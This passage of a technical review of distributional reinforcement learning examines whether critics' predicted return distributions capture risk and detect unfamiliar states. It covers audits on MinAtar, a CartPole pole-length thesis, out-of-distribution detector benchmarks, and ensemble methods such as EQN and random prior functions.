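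In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) trained IQN and C51 on much simpler tasks, using freshly sampled real returns and no bootstrapping. Both closely reproduced distributions with two, three or four peaks. This gives some support to the idea that the targets cause the problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of bootstrapping from that of a changing policy.

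### Attempted repairs

Prasad tried ensembling, risk-sensitive training and recalibration, and none of them produced reliable predictions on MinAtar.

The ensemble averaged the quantiles of five QR-DQN networks that learned from shared experience. The audit refuted 81% of the ensemble's strongest predictions in Breakout, compared with 95% for a single member. The figures were 98% and 100% in Seaquest, and 57% and 95% in Asterix. The audit confirmed trade-offs in eight of the ensemble's 147 Breakout states and in none of its states from the other games. Averaging probably removed some of the errors specific to each network.

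Risk-sensitive agents chose the action with the highest predicted average return over the worst 25% of outcomes (CVaR), and their training targets used the same rule. They scored well, but the audit refuted 88–98% of their strongest predictions and confirmed none, so training them to avoid bad outcomes didn't make their predictions of those outcomes accurate.

Recalibration used some of the audited states to learn a rule for converting predicted excess into real excess. The rule could stretch or shrink the predictions but not reverse their order. On the two RiskyGrid versions, it preserved 98–99% of the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, it shrank the strongest predictions to 12–22% of their size, and they no longer indicated any real trade-off. Prasad concludes that the critics lack the information, not just the correct scale. That may be right, but in games with hardly any trade-offs, even a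 correct recalibration would shrink the predictions to almost nothing.

False predictions were also hard to identify without rollouts. A classifier using 13 features of the predicted distributions did no better than one using the size of the excess alone. Disagreement between sibling agents did not help either, with an AUROC of 0.48 among the strongest predictions. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random false prediction above a random true one, so 0.5 is chance.

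The audit didn't test conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust a model's intervals until they contain the outcome at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) applies this method to a learned return distribution to produce intervals meant to contain the return 90% of the time. This could correct the width on average, but because the 90% rate is itself an average, the intervals could still be too wide in some states and too narrow in others.

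### Acting on the learned CVaR

A distribution with the wrong shape could still be useful if its low end showed which action was safer. Prasad tested this on top-ranked states where the two actions clearly differed in real CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. The table shows how often choosing by the critic's predicted CVaR gave the safer action, followed by the result of choosing by the mean.

| Game | QR-DQN | C51 | IQN |
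|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% vs 44% | 65% vs 71% | 79% vs 42% |
| Seaquest | 34% vs 63% | 28% vs 56% | 51% vs 49% |
| Asterix | 52% vs 48% | 36% vs 57% | 47% vs 73% |

With QR-DQN, choosing actions by predicted CVaR worked much better than choosing by the mean in Breakout, but worse in Seaquest. In Breakout, it lost an average of 0.20 in real CVaR compared with always picking the safer action, while choosing by the mean lost 1.36. In Seaquest, the losses were 0.65 and 0.30 respectively. The samples are small, with 27 states for Breakout and 35 for Seaquest. Still, an operator would have no obvious way to know in advance whether using the predicted CVaR would help or do harm in a given game.

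The good result in Breakout may show only that the critic's low quantiles ranked the two actions more accurately than its mean did, not that the critic estimated risk well. The audit confirmed no trade-offs in these games, so one action was probably better than the other at nearly every quantile. The safer action would then usually also have the higher real mean.

### Measurements of the absolute spread

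Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, measured the width of learned return distributions on four simulated robots. After a million training steps, they froze each policy, ran it to collect real returns, and divided the critic's standard deviation by that of the real returns. A ratio of 1 would be correct. They tested IQN and three critics that represent a distribution by a set of sample returns, including their own method, SVDRL.

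| Robot | IQN | MD3QN | Energy MMD | SVDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.01 | 1.64 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Walker2d | 4.85 | 1.94 | 2.84 | 1.34 |
| Hopper | 11.18 | 6.69 | 21.97 | 2.95 |
| Ant | 1.24 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

IQN overstated the spread on every robot. The ratio of its predicted spread to the real spread varied ninefold between robots, so an alarm threshold tuned on one would be useless on another. If the ratio were constant, the operator could correct for it by raising the threshold. Two of the critics understated the spread on Ant by about a quarter, and another version of SVDRL had a ratio of 0.51 there.

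A wide distribution can also be centred on the wrong value. The middle 80% of IQN's predicted distribution should have contained 80% of the real returns. It contained 5% on HalfCheetah, and no more than 46% on any robot, because the predicted means were wrong. Once Haußmann and Kandemir removed the error in the means, it contained between 85% and 100%, so the spread was too large. An operator who noticed returns falling outside the predicted range might wrongly conclude that the spread was too small.

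Comparisons between critics depend on which policy produces the rollouts. *Value Flows* (2025) introduced a critic that generates returns by gradually transforming random noise, and tested it on a simulated robot-manipulation task. Its predicted distribution was about three times closer to the real returns than the best competitor's. C51 predicted a noisy distribution with several peaks, and CODAC, a quantile-based critic, predicted one that collapsed to a single peak.

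Groom and colleagues object that this kind of test compares critics trained under different, changing policies with returns from a separate policy. When they repeated the comparison on the same task, using one frozen policy for both training and rollouts, the ranking reversed. C51 had the lowest error at 12.2, followed by CODAC at 16.4 and IQN at 16.7, while Value Flows had 54.2. The reversal shows that a critic can look badly calibrated because the test uses the wrong policy. It doesn't show which critic had the best spread, because the error measure combines mistakes in the mean with mistakes in the width.

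Some critics predict less spread than they should. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) shows that one training objective can make the predicted distribution collapse in a simple chain of states while its mean stays about as good as that of more accurate critics, so checking the mean would not reveal the problem. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (2026) argues that accumulated errors in bootstrapped targets push the predictions of ordinary diffusion critics, which generate returns from noise, towards a bell curve. A bell curve can have the right standard deviation and still fail to show a rare, disastrous return.

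Groom and colleagues identify a further cause in their own critic, which matches sorted noise samples to sorted returns. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the return is always 0 or one where it is always 10. Each recorded transition includes only one of these states, so the returns used to train the critic on that transition are either all 0 or all 10. The critic learns the average of the two at every quantile, and predicts a return that is always 5. The real standard deviation is 5, but the predicted one is zero, however often the agent has taken the action.

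## What happens to the spread in unfamiliar states

Training doesn't constrain the spread in states far from the data, so only experiments can show whether it rises there. The most direct experiment is in a bachelor's thesis, which tested one agent on one simple task. A much larger literature covers novelty detection in reinforcement learning, but its detectors use other signals.

### Three kinds of novelty

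An observation can be unlike any in training, for example when a broken sensor reports zero. The dynamics can also change while each observation still looks normal, as on the icy morning in the earlier traffic example. Or a state can be rare but valid, meaning it belongs to the training environment but the agent seldom visits it. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of high speeds in a lunar landing game, which a well-trained agent rarely reaches.

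Published definitions don't match this division exactly. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change the agent's observations, from semantic anomalies, which change the environment's dynamics. Rare but valid states fit neither definition, while Prashant and colleagues put them in the same category as states with highly random outcomes, even if the agent knows those states well.

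A critic that receives only the current state and action always predicts the same distribution for the same input. If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres ahead, the critic predicts the same spread on ice as on a dry road, because its input doesn't distinguish the two. The spread can change only after the ice has led to skids or near-collisions that were rare in training, and by then a warning may be too late. A critic whose input includes several recent frames, as in Atari, could in principle respond to a change in how things move.

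An unseen observation changes the critic's input, so the spread can widen or narrow in response. In a rare but valid state, the prediction is partly learned and partly carried over from similar states. A wide distribution there might mean that the critic has had too little training, or that returns from that state really do vary widely.

Delayed observations are particularly hard to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for novelty detectors, simulates a slow sensor by replacing each recorded observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every observation is still an ordinary state, so a detector that checks states one at a time can't detect the delay, and a critic's spread shouldn't reveal it either.

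### Changing the pole length in CartPole

*Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks* (Stan, 2025) tested the spread under changed dynamics in CartPole, a task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far, the cart moves too far from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the pole's length.

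Stan trained a QR-DQN agent with ten quantiles and γ = 0.99 on a pole of length 0.5. The agent played 100 episodes at each of nine pole lengths, without further learning. Stan measured the interquartile range for the chosen action at every step and averaged it over the second half of each episode.

| Pole length | Compared with training | Mean interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one fifth | 0.599 |
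| 0.45 | 10% shorter | 0.186 |
| 0.5 | same | 0.185 |
| 0.55 | 10% longer | 0.185 |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 2.180 |
| 2.0 | 4 times | 2.637 |
| 3.0 | 6 times | 2.195 |
| 10.0 | 20 times | 1.449 |
| 20.0 | 40 times | 1.034 |

The spread hardly changed when the pole was 10% longer or shorter, and the agent still balanced those poles for the full 500 steps. At length 2.0, the spread was about 14 times as large as at the training length. Stan's rule flagged an environment as different if the mean spread rose by more than 0.01. This rule separated the six large changes from the two small ones.

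CartPole has no randomness after the starting position, so the correct interquartile range in any state is zero or close to it. The values in the table, including the 0.185 at the training length, are therefore almost entirely error. They are small compared with the return, which approaches 100 for an agent that balances the pole indefinitely. The spread can still serve Stan's purpose if its error is larger in unfamiliar states.

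The spread peaked at a pole length of 2.0 and then fell, so the longest pole had less than half the spread of one a tenth as long. This contradicts Stan's description of the spread as rising in step with the size of the change, and it means an operator could not use the spread to judge how far conditions had moved from training. The spread may have fallen because longer poles tip over more slowly, which would keep the angular velocity closer to values the critic had trained on, but the experiment doesn't test this.

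### Unfamiliar or just about to fall?

Because the critic doesn't receive the pole's length, it predicts the same spread for the same starting position and action whatever the length. Any later difference must come from the states the agent visits. With poles of length 2.0 and above, many episodes ended early because the agent failed to keep the pole balanced, so these episodes contain a large share of states in which the pole is about to fall.

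Near-fall states could have a wide predicted distribution even with the standard pole. Near the angle at which the pole can no longer be saved, a tiny difference in angle separates states with a return near 100 from states with only a few more steps of reward. A network that blends neighbouring states would mix these returns in its prediction. The critic's early training data probably included many such states, because the agent had not yet learned to balance, so they need not be unfamiliar.

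Averaging over the second half of each episode makes the problem worse. The second half of a 20-step episode is the final ten steps, when the pole is falling, while the second half of a full episode is 250 steps of balancing. So the comparison may be mostly between failure and success. The critic's predicted mean should also drop when the pole is about to fall, but Stan doesn't report it, so the thesis doesn't show that the spread adds any information beyond the mean.

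Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, leave out changes that make the agent fail soon afterwards. They argue that such failures are trivial to detect and that the aim is to warn before disaster. The best evidence in the thesis that the spread can rise before a failure comes from a single pole length, 0.1, where the spread more than tripled although the agent still completed all 500 steps. Stan suggests that a very short pole responds sharply to small pushes, which could take the agent into states it seldom met in training.

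The experiment also used a single training seed. Prasad's sibling agents reproduced very little of each other's predicted risk, so a CartPole agent trained with another seed might show a different pattern. The 0.01 rule applies to an average over 100 episodes, and the thesis gives no AUROC, so its results provide little evidence on whether an alarm would work within a single episode.

### Early tests of value uncertainty

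Several earlier studies also used the agent's own value estimates to detect novelty, but they measured model uncertainty rather than the spread of a return distribution.

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cross a 12-by-4 grid from the left half to a target in the right half. They then swapped the two sides, so the agents received observations they had never encountered. In networks with ten output heads, each trained on a different random share of the data, the heads' outputs differed more in the swapped grid than in the original throughout training.

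Dropout was less reliable. This method switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its repeated predictions vary. At some stages of training, the variation was higher in the familiar grid than in the new one. The dropout networks also predicted a standard deviation for the outcome, which resembles a learned spread, but the detection test did not use it. The grid world had deterministic moves, and Sedlmeier and colleagues left random environments for later work.

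Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to Stan's set-up. They changed CartPole's pole length from 0.5 to 2.0 and measured disagreement between several value networks. The AUROC averaged 0.88 over five trials (range 0.83 to 0.99). On Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, this method's best average was only about 0.60. They tested detectors only on altered versions where the trained agent failed, so near-fall states could explain part of their CartPole result too.

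Three of Danesh and Fern's seven agents were IQN agents, which have distributional critics, but they didn't use the critics' spread as a signal. They adapted the IQN design to predict future observations and scored each step by the gap between the predicted and actual observations. Averaged over this detector and three alternatives, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the environment, but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed dynamics. There were also false alarms on roughly 9–18% of normal steps.

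Nasvytis and colleagues made the task harder by changing only the pattern of noise. Their agents trained with independent noise at every step. Partway through a test episode, the noise became correlated over time but kept the same strength. A dirty camera lens similarly causes a run of related errors instead of isolated ones.

PEDM, an earlier detector that uses several networks to predict the next state and scores the prediction error, was close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the dynamics. A critic that receives one observation at a time would probably also miss the change in observation noise, since no single observation looks noisier than before. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics over windows of ten steps, and scored between 0.60 and 0.99 on the observation noise. However, PEDM often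 did better than DEXTER on large and sudden changes. When a severe constant offset shifted the agent's actions in CartPole, PEDM scored 1.0 and DEXTER 0.71.

### Recent detectors

Newer detectors mostly examine transitions or whole stretches of an episode. Prashant and colleagues train five networks to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and flag a transition if all five reconstruct the next state unusually badly. This can reveal changed dynamics even when both states look familiar. Prashant and colleagues compare this method with a dropout version of Sedlmeier and colleagues' value uncertainty. The table shows the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar states in the original environment and for detecting altered physical parameters, such as gravity.

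| Environment | Value uncertainty, unfamiliar states | Value uncertainty, altered physics | Transition model, unfamiliar states | Transition model, altered physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.583 | 0.852 | 0.714 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.376 | 0.936 | 0.860 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.614 | 0.797 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.771 | 0.737 |

Value uncertainty detected unfamiliar states nearly as well as the transition model did, and slightly better on Pendulum. In every environment, it was worse at detecting altered physics, and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it did worse than chance. A signal that depends only on the current state would be expected to show this pattern.

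The test for unfamiliar states compared frequently visited states with predictable transitions against rarely visited states with highly random ones. A detector such as a critic's spread could therefore score well by responding to randomness instead of novelty.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two, calculated for each number in the observation: its mean over the last ten steps and how similar its latest value is to the others. On the correlated observation noise, the AUROC was 0.84–0.96 for CartPole and 0.77–0.87 for Reacher, a simulated robot arm. When the noise affected the dynamics, it was 0.77–0.87 for CartPole and 0.70–0.87 for Reacher. The detector took about two seconds to train, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. But no detector was best for every kind of change. On severe random disturbances to Reacher's actions, DEEDEE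 scored only 0.65, while PEDM scored 0.99.

The largest comparison, in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), covers fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The paper introduces a detector, ACTI, with two networks. One predicts how the state will change after an action, and the other predicts the same change in reverse. ACTI compares how well the two predictions fit, checks whether the difference is normal for that point in the episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

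ACTI had the highest average AUROC at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. Disagreement between networks that predict the next state scored 0.864. Mittag and colleagues found the reverse prediction unnecessary and recommend a simpler version without it. Averaging over 20 steps helped more, raising the AUROC by 0.04 over single-step scoring at the middle level of severity. An operator could smooth a critic's spread in the same way.

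Three of the four kinds of anomaly in the main comparison altered the recorded observations, and the fourth was a stuck actuator. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about detecting changes such as a longer pole. Small changes in dynamics can be much harder to detect. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) tested detectors built on a frozen world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. For the weakest changes, the size of the prediction errors gave an AUROC of only 0.44–0.60. Scoring the errors in the directions that weak changes tend to produce worked better. The delay before an alarm depended on how quickly evidence accumulated over successive transitions, whereas a single reading of the spread doesn't accumulate evidence.

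The large comparison also exposed a common flaw in earlier tests. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find anomalies in episodes that contained none, because their scores drifted during the episode. Both benchmark papers correct for this by comparing each score with one from an unaltered episode at the same step. In *OOD-RL-Bench*'s LunarLander tests, the correction reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

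Stan's comparison lacks this control, since the second half of a short episode covers different steps from the second half of a full one. Matching the steps would help, but the altered episode would still contain the fall and the near-fall states. Removing those states would require comparing states with similar predicted means.

Neither of the two benchmark papers includes the spread of a critic's return distribution as a baseline, and neither do the tests by Sedlmeier and colleagues, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, Prashant and colleagues, and Aljaafari and colleagues. The spread therefore can't yet be compared with PEDM or DEXTER on the same test. Adding it would be fairly easy, because *OOD-RL-Bench* accepts new detectors and a QR-DQN agent could replace its LunarLander agent, which is a variant of DQN, the mean-only counterpart of QR-DQN.

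### Two states with the same spread

Even a spread that reliably rose in new states would be hard to interpret in a random environment. Suppose a critic with four quantiles predicts the same returns, −1.5, −1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, in two states. In one, the agent faces the gamble from the earlier table, which it has taken a million times, and the prediction is correct. In the other, it faces the unopened door from the earlier example, where the return is always 3, and the four predicted values are arbitrary results of extrapolation.

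Both predictions have a standard deviation of 2 and an interquartile range of 4, so no threshold on either measure can flag the door without also flagging the gamble. The operator needs the warning before the agent opens the door, but the two predictions would separate only with more experience. The predictions for the door should then move towards 3, while those for the gamble stay where they are.

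CartPole avoids this confusion because it contains no gambles. Stan expects the method to extend to random environments, but acknowledges that it would be harder there to tell whether a rise in the spread came from a changed environment or from ordinary variation. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in measuring risk. They warn that the variance of a network's quantiles is a poor estimate of outcome uncertainty, because a lack of data in unfamiliar states can also affect it.

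The spread can also miss a new situation, because the predicted distribution there may be narrow. Prashant and colleagues compare value uncertainty with the probability of the transition that just occurred. If value uncertainty is low but the transition was very unlikely, they treat the case as abnormal, because the environment may have changed in a way that the value estimate cannot reflect. If value uncertainty is high but the transition was ordinary, they treat the case as normal and attribute the uncertainty to an unfamiliar state further ahead. A familiar gamble further ahead would also widen a return distribution. A transition model can therefore catch some changes that the spread misses, but it can't show whether a wide distribution comes from chance or ignorance.

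Comparing several critics is the usual way to distinguish irreducible noise from a real change in conditions. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses the variance between critics as a sign of novelty, but cautions that this variance alone does not separate the two.

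## Using several networks to separate ignorance from chance

Training several critics from different random starting weights can distinguish the familiar gamble from the unopened door, even when a single critic predicts the same distribution for both. The critics' predictions for the gamble should match because they all learn from it, but their predictions for the door may differ widely because they have no data on it and each extrapolates differently. Ensemble disagreement, the variance between the critics' predictions for the same input, is therefore a natural measure of model uncertainty.

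### Splitting the variance

Several later methods build on the one in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose there are several networks, each of which predicts a list of quantiles, and yᵢ is the i-th quantile in the list. With i running over the quantiles and k over the networks, Clements and colleagues define:

model uncertainty = Eᵢ[Varₖ(yᵢ)]

outcome uncertainty = Varᵢ(Eₖ[yᵢ])

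The first formula measures how much the networks differ on each quantile, then averages this over the quantiles. The second averages the networks' quantiles into a single distribution and measures its variance. The paper proves that the two add up to the total variance of the pooled outputs. Averaging the quantiles of five networks, as Prasad did, keeps only the spread of outcomes and discards the disagreement between networks.

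Strictly, the formulas cover every network that is plausible given the data, which is far more than anyone can train. Clements and colleagues therefore estimate both quantities from just two networks, A and B:

model uncertainty ≈ ½ Eᵢ[(yᵢᴬ − yᵢᴮ)²]

outcome uncertainty ≈ Covᵢ(yᵢᴬ, yᵢᴮ)

The covariance, Cov, is large only if both networks predict a wide distribution. If one network's distribution is wide because of an accident of training, the other's is unlikely to be wide for the same reason, and such accidents cancel out on average. Both estimates are correct on average if A and B are independent samples of the plausible networks. The table applies both estimates to three invented pairs of networks with three quantiles each.

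| Network A | Network B | Variance of A alone | Model uncertainty | Outcome uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 8/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 2/3 | 50 | 2/3 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 8/3 | 0 | 8/3 |

Network A is the same in the top and bottom rows, so telling them apart requires network B's predictions as well. If B also predicts 0, 2 and 4, the estimated share of the variance due to chance is 100%. If B predicts 2 with certainty, that share is zero. In the middle row, each network's distribution is narrow, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, but the two means are 10 apart.

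These cases also show why one network's variance is a biased measure of outcome uncertainty. Networks can disagree about the distribution's shape, as in the top row, or its mean, as in the middle row, and model uncertainty is the sum of the two. On average, a single network's variance equals the outcome uncertainty plus the disagreement about shape. It is therefore too high whenever the shape is in doubt, and one network isn't enough to tell by how much. So a single critic's spread can reflect some ignorance, but not disagreement about the mean, which matters most to an operator who relies on the predicted mean.

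The bias hurt performance in a small grid world with a cliff. The path along the ledge had a mean return of 4.8, but wind had a 5% chance of knocking the agent off. The safe path always returned 4. Clements and colleagues trained two cautious agents, and both learned to take the safe path. The agent that measured risk by the variance of a single network's quantiles took longer to learn this, and fell more often, than the one that used the covariance.

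Two networks are enough only if their errors on different quantiles are fairly independent, so that averaging over many quantiles can replace averaging over many networks. If both networks overestimate every quantile, the estimate of model uncertainty will probably be too low. In a toy regression problem, networks with 10 units per layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor estimates. With 100 units per layer, the estimates were close to those from an ensemble of 20 networks.

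### Two alarms for a simulated truck

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, used both kinds of uncertainty as warning signals. Their agent drove a simulated 12-metre truck across a road with passing cars, some of them hidden until the truck came close. At each step it chose to stop, cruise or go. The reward was 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or near miss. The cars never braked for the truck, which made collisions more common and differences between agents easier to measure.

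The Ensemble Quantile Networks agent, or EQN, has ten IQN critics. It compares the outcome uncertainty and the model uncertainty of its chosen action with separate limits. If either exceeds its limit, a backup policy stops the truck before the intersection, or follows the agent's choice if it is too late to stop. EQN measures outcome uncertainty as Clements and colleagues do, by the variance of the averaged quantiles. For model uncertainty, it uses only the variance between the ten predicted means. This measure would miss the disagreement between the predictions 0, 2, 4 and 2, 2, 2, which have the same mean.

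The table shows the results in dense traffic like that used in training, averaged over five training seeds with 1,000 test episodes each. The limits are standard deviations in units of return.

| Agent | Limit on quantile spread | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single IQN | none | – | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Single IQN | 3 | – | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| Single IQN | 2 | – | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
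| Single IQN | 1 | – | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| EQN | none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | 1 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The spread of a single critic's return distribution was a useful warning here, but of risk in familiar traffic, not of unfamiliar states. In one episode, a car slowed down behind another that was turning, and the agent expected it to turn as well. The critic still gave a low probability to a collision, which raised the variance for "go" to 12. Any limit below that would have stopped the truck. Preventing the last few collisions made crossings slower, since tightening the limit from 2 to 1 lowered the collision rate by 0.2 percentage points and added 22 seconds to the average crossing.

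Adding a limit on disagreement let EQN avoid all collisions while losing much less time. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the critics still disagree about them afterwards. The evidence for this is thin, because the improvement from 0.3% to zero means only about three fewer collisions in 1,000 episodes.

In a separate test, Hoel and colleagues created unfamiliar traffic by raising the cars' top speed from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to as much as 25. The truck started near the intersection with a clear view, to keep outcome uncertainty out of the test. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions became more common as the cars got faster. A strict limit prevented the increase, but more episodes ended with the truck still waiting when time ran out. An ensemble that predicted only means showed the same pattern.

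This result supports disagreement as a warning of unfamiliar states, but it isn't evidence about quantile spread, because the test with faster cars didn't try a limit on the spread. The change was also fairly easy to detect, because the agent observes the speed of each visible car and none of the critics had trained on a car at 23 metres per second.

### Random prior functions

Different starting weights may not make networks disagree enough in unfamiliar states. EQN therefore gives each critic a second network with random weights that never change, called a random prior function. The prediction of critic k is

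Zₖ = fₖ + βpₖ

where fₖ is the part that learns, pₖ is the fixed prior, and β sets the prior's influence. In familiar states, training adjusts fₖ until it cancels the prior. Elsewhere it has no such pressure, so the differences between the priors remain.

For example, suppose the correct return in a familiar state is 5, and two critics have scaled priors of 2 and −4 there. Their trained parts learn 3 and 9, so both critics predict 5. In an unfamiliar state, the trained parts might still output 3 and 9, while the priors change to −6 and 1. The critics then predict −3 and 10.

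Each critic also trains on a different random half of the experience, which adds some variety. Hoel and colleagues varied β and the number of networks in the ensemble that predicted only means. In familiar traffic, values of β from 0 to 1,000 gave collision rates between 1.5% and 3.0%, and ensembles of 3, 10 and 30 networks had rates of 3.0%, 1.5% and 1.9%. But both settings strongly affected how well the alarm detected fast cars, so an operator can't judge from performance in familiar traffic whether the alarm will work elsewhere. If β is too small, the critics' estimates differ too little, and if it is too large, the trained part has difficulty cancelling the prior. The right value also depends on the size of the rewards.

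The ensembles took much longer to train than the single networks. On a desktop computer, DQN took 12 hours, IQN 24, the mean-only ensemble 72 and EQN 96, although Hoel and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed.

A design that needs less computation shares most of one network among the critics and gives each its own output layer, or head. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, timed a QR-DQN agent with ten such heads. Each iteration took about 12% longer on a graphics processor, and about 60% longer on an ordinary processor, than with a single head. However, heads that share most of their weights may also make the same mistakes.

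### Mixing different kinds of critic

Networks can also differ because they represent the return distribution differently. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2024) combine quantile critics, as in QR-DQN, with categorical critics, as in C51. They argue that the two kinds extrapolate differently even after training on the same data.

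One of their experiments is also relevant to the spread of a single critic's predictions. In a grid with no rewards, agents always chose the action whose predicted distribution scored highest on some statistic, such as variance. If variance is higher in unfamiliar states, this rule should lead the agent to explore. How much the agents explored depended strongly on whether the critic was quantile or categorical, so the link between spread and novelty depends partly on the output format.

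The mixed ensemble explores by adding a bonus for disagreement to the predicted value of each action. It measures disagreement as the average Wasserstein distance between the critics' distributions, which reflects differences in both mean and shape. Zanger and colleagues tested it on Deep Sea, where only one sequence of moves leads to the reward. In grids of up to 100 by 100, it roughly halved the median number of unrewarded episodes compared with earlier methods. Ensembles with only one kind of critic did clearly worse. In a three-dimensional maze that the agent saw as images, the mixed ensemble was the only method to find the goal object in all ten training runs at every difficulty level. On a wider set of benchmarks, it used four networks, while two competing methods used at least 20.

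These results show that disagreement can guide an agent to new states, but they don't measure whether it stays low in familiar ones, as an alarm would require. This is a particular problem for an ensemble that mixes quantile and categorical critics, because the two types approximate the same distribution differently and so disagree slightly even with unlimited data. Zanger and colleagues show that giving each critic more outputs can reduce this disagreement.

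### Measuring distance from the data

Other methods estimate model uncertainty from how far a state is from the training data. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) compared two such methods with an ensemble and with dropout. They added each method to a DQN agent on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm. They then replaced the agent's observations with random noise.

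The ensemble and dropout were poor at detecting the noise, while deep kernel learning and an evidential network were very good. Deep kernel learning compresses each state into a short code and feeds it to a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with the code's distance from reference points learned in training. The evidential network estimates how densely the training states cover the region around the new state, and treats a low density as a lack of evidence. Both methods also responded consistently to noisy observations in CartPole. No method was guaranteed to detect disturbed actions, which were the hardest change to detect.

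The evidential network was also the only method whose model uncertainty fell during training, as it should when data accumulate. The ensemble's uncertainty rose or didn't settle. Charpentier and colleagues don't include random prior functions in their ensemble, which may partly explain its poor results. The ensemble in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's longer-pole test did much better on CartPole. Deep kernel learning doesn't separate model uncertainty from outcome uncertainty.

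### Too few or too similar networks

Disagreement between networks doesn't measure an error they all share. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues point out that a shared architecture and learning rule can make the members of an ensemble converge on nearly the same predictions. If all the critics predict a return of 5 behind a door where the return is 3, their disagreement is zero, although every prediction is off by 2.

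Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the squared gap between the average prediction and the training target, which would be 4 in this example. Their ten-headed agent used the result to choose which past experiences to train on again. Its median score across 57 Atari games was higher than that of an otherwise identical agent that chose them by prediction error alone. However, the extra term would come too late to serve as a warning, because the target includes the reward and the next state, which the agent would observe only after opening the door. An unlucky toss of a familiar gamble would also increase the gap.

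Adding more networks doesn't reliably help. Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, used disagreement between critic networks on each quantile of the return to guide exploration. In a search for a small target inside a cube, the average return was −12.7 with two critics, −8.8 with three and −15.1 with ten. They had no explanation for this, and the results varied widely between the 24 training runs. On a simulated hopping robot, three critics did better than two. They also proposed using high disagreement as a warning after deployment, but did not test this.

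The size of the disagreement can depend on training settings as well as on missing data. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), when the data leave a prediction undetermined, the disagreement is noise left over from the networks' random starting weights. In the case the paper analyses, doubling the scale of this noise quadruples the variance between networks trained on the same data. When the training objective determines the predictions, disagreement falls below the true model uncertainty.

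This criticism applies most directly to a fixed limit on disagreement. A limit of 1 would mean something different after every change to the training settings, although a ranking of states could survive the change of scale. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed data set, still uses ensemble disagreement to detect unfamiliar states, but first normalises it with conformal calibration because its scale varies from task to task.

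### Ignorance one step ahead

Another problem is that critics trained on the same bootstrapped target can make similar predictions even when that target is itself a guess. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only "one-step" uncertainty, not uncertainty about the whole return.

Suppose an agent learns from a fixed data set that covers a corridor but not the door at its end. Opening the door always returns 3, but two critics predict 0 and 40. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the step to the door, the correct value one step earlier is 2.7. If both critics learn from the average prediction of 20, they predict 18 there. The critics then disagree by 40 at the door but not at all one step before it, where both predictions are more than 15 too high.

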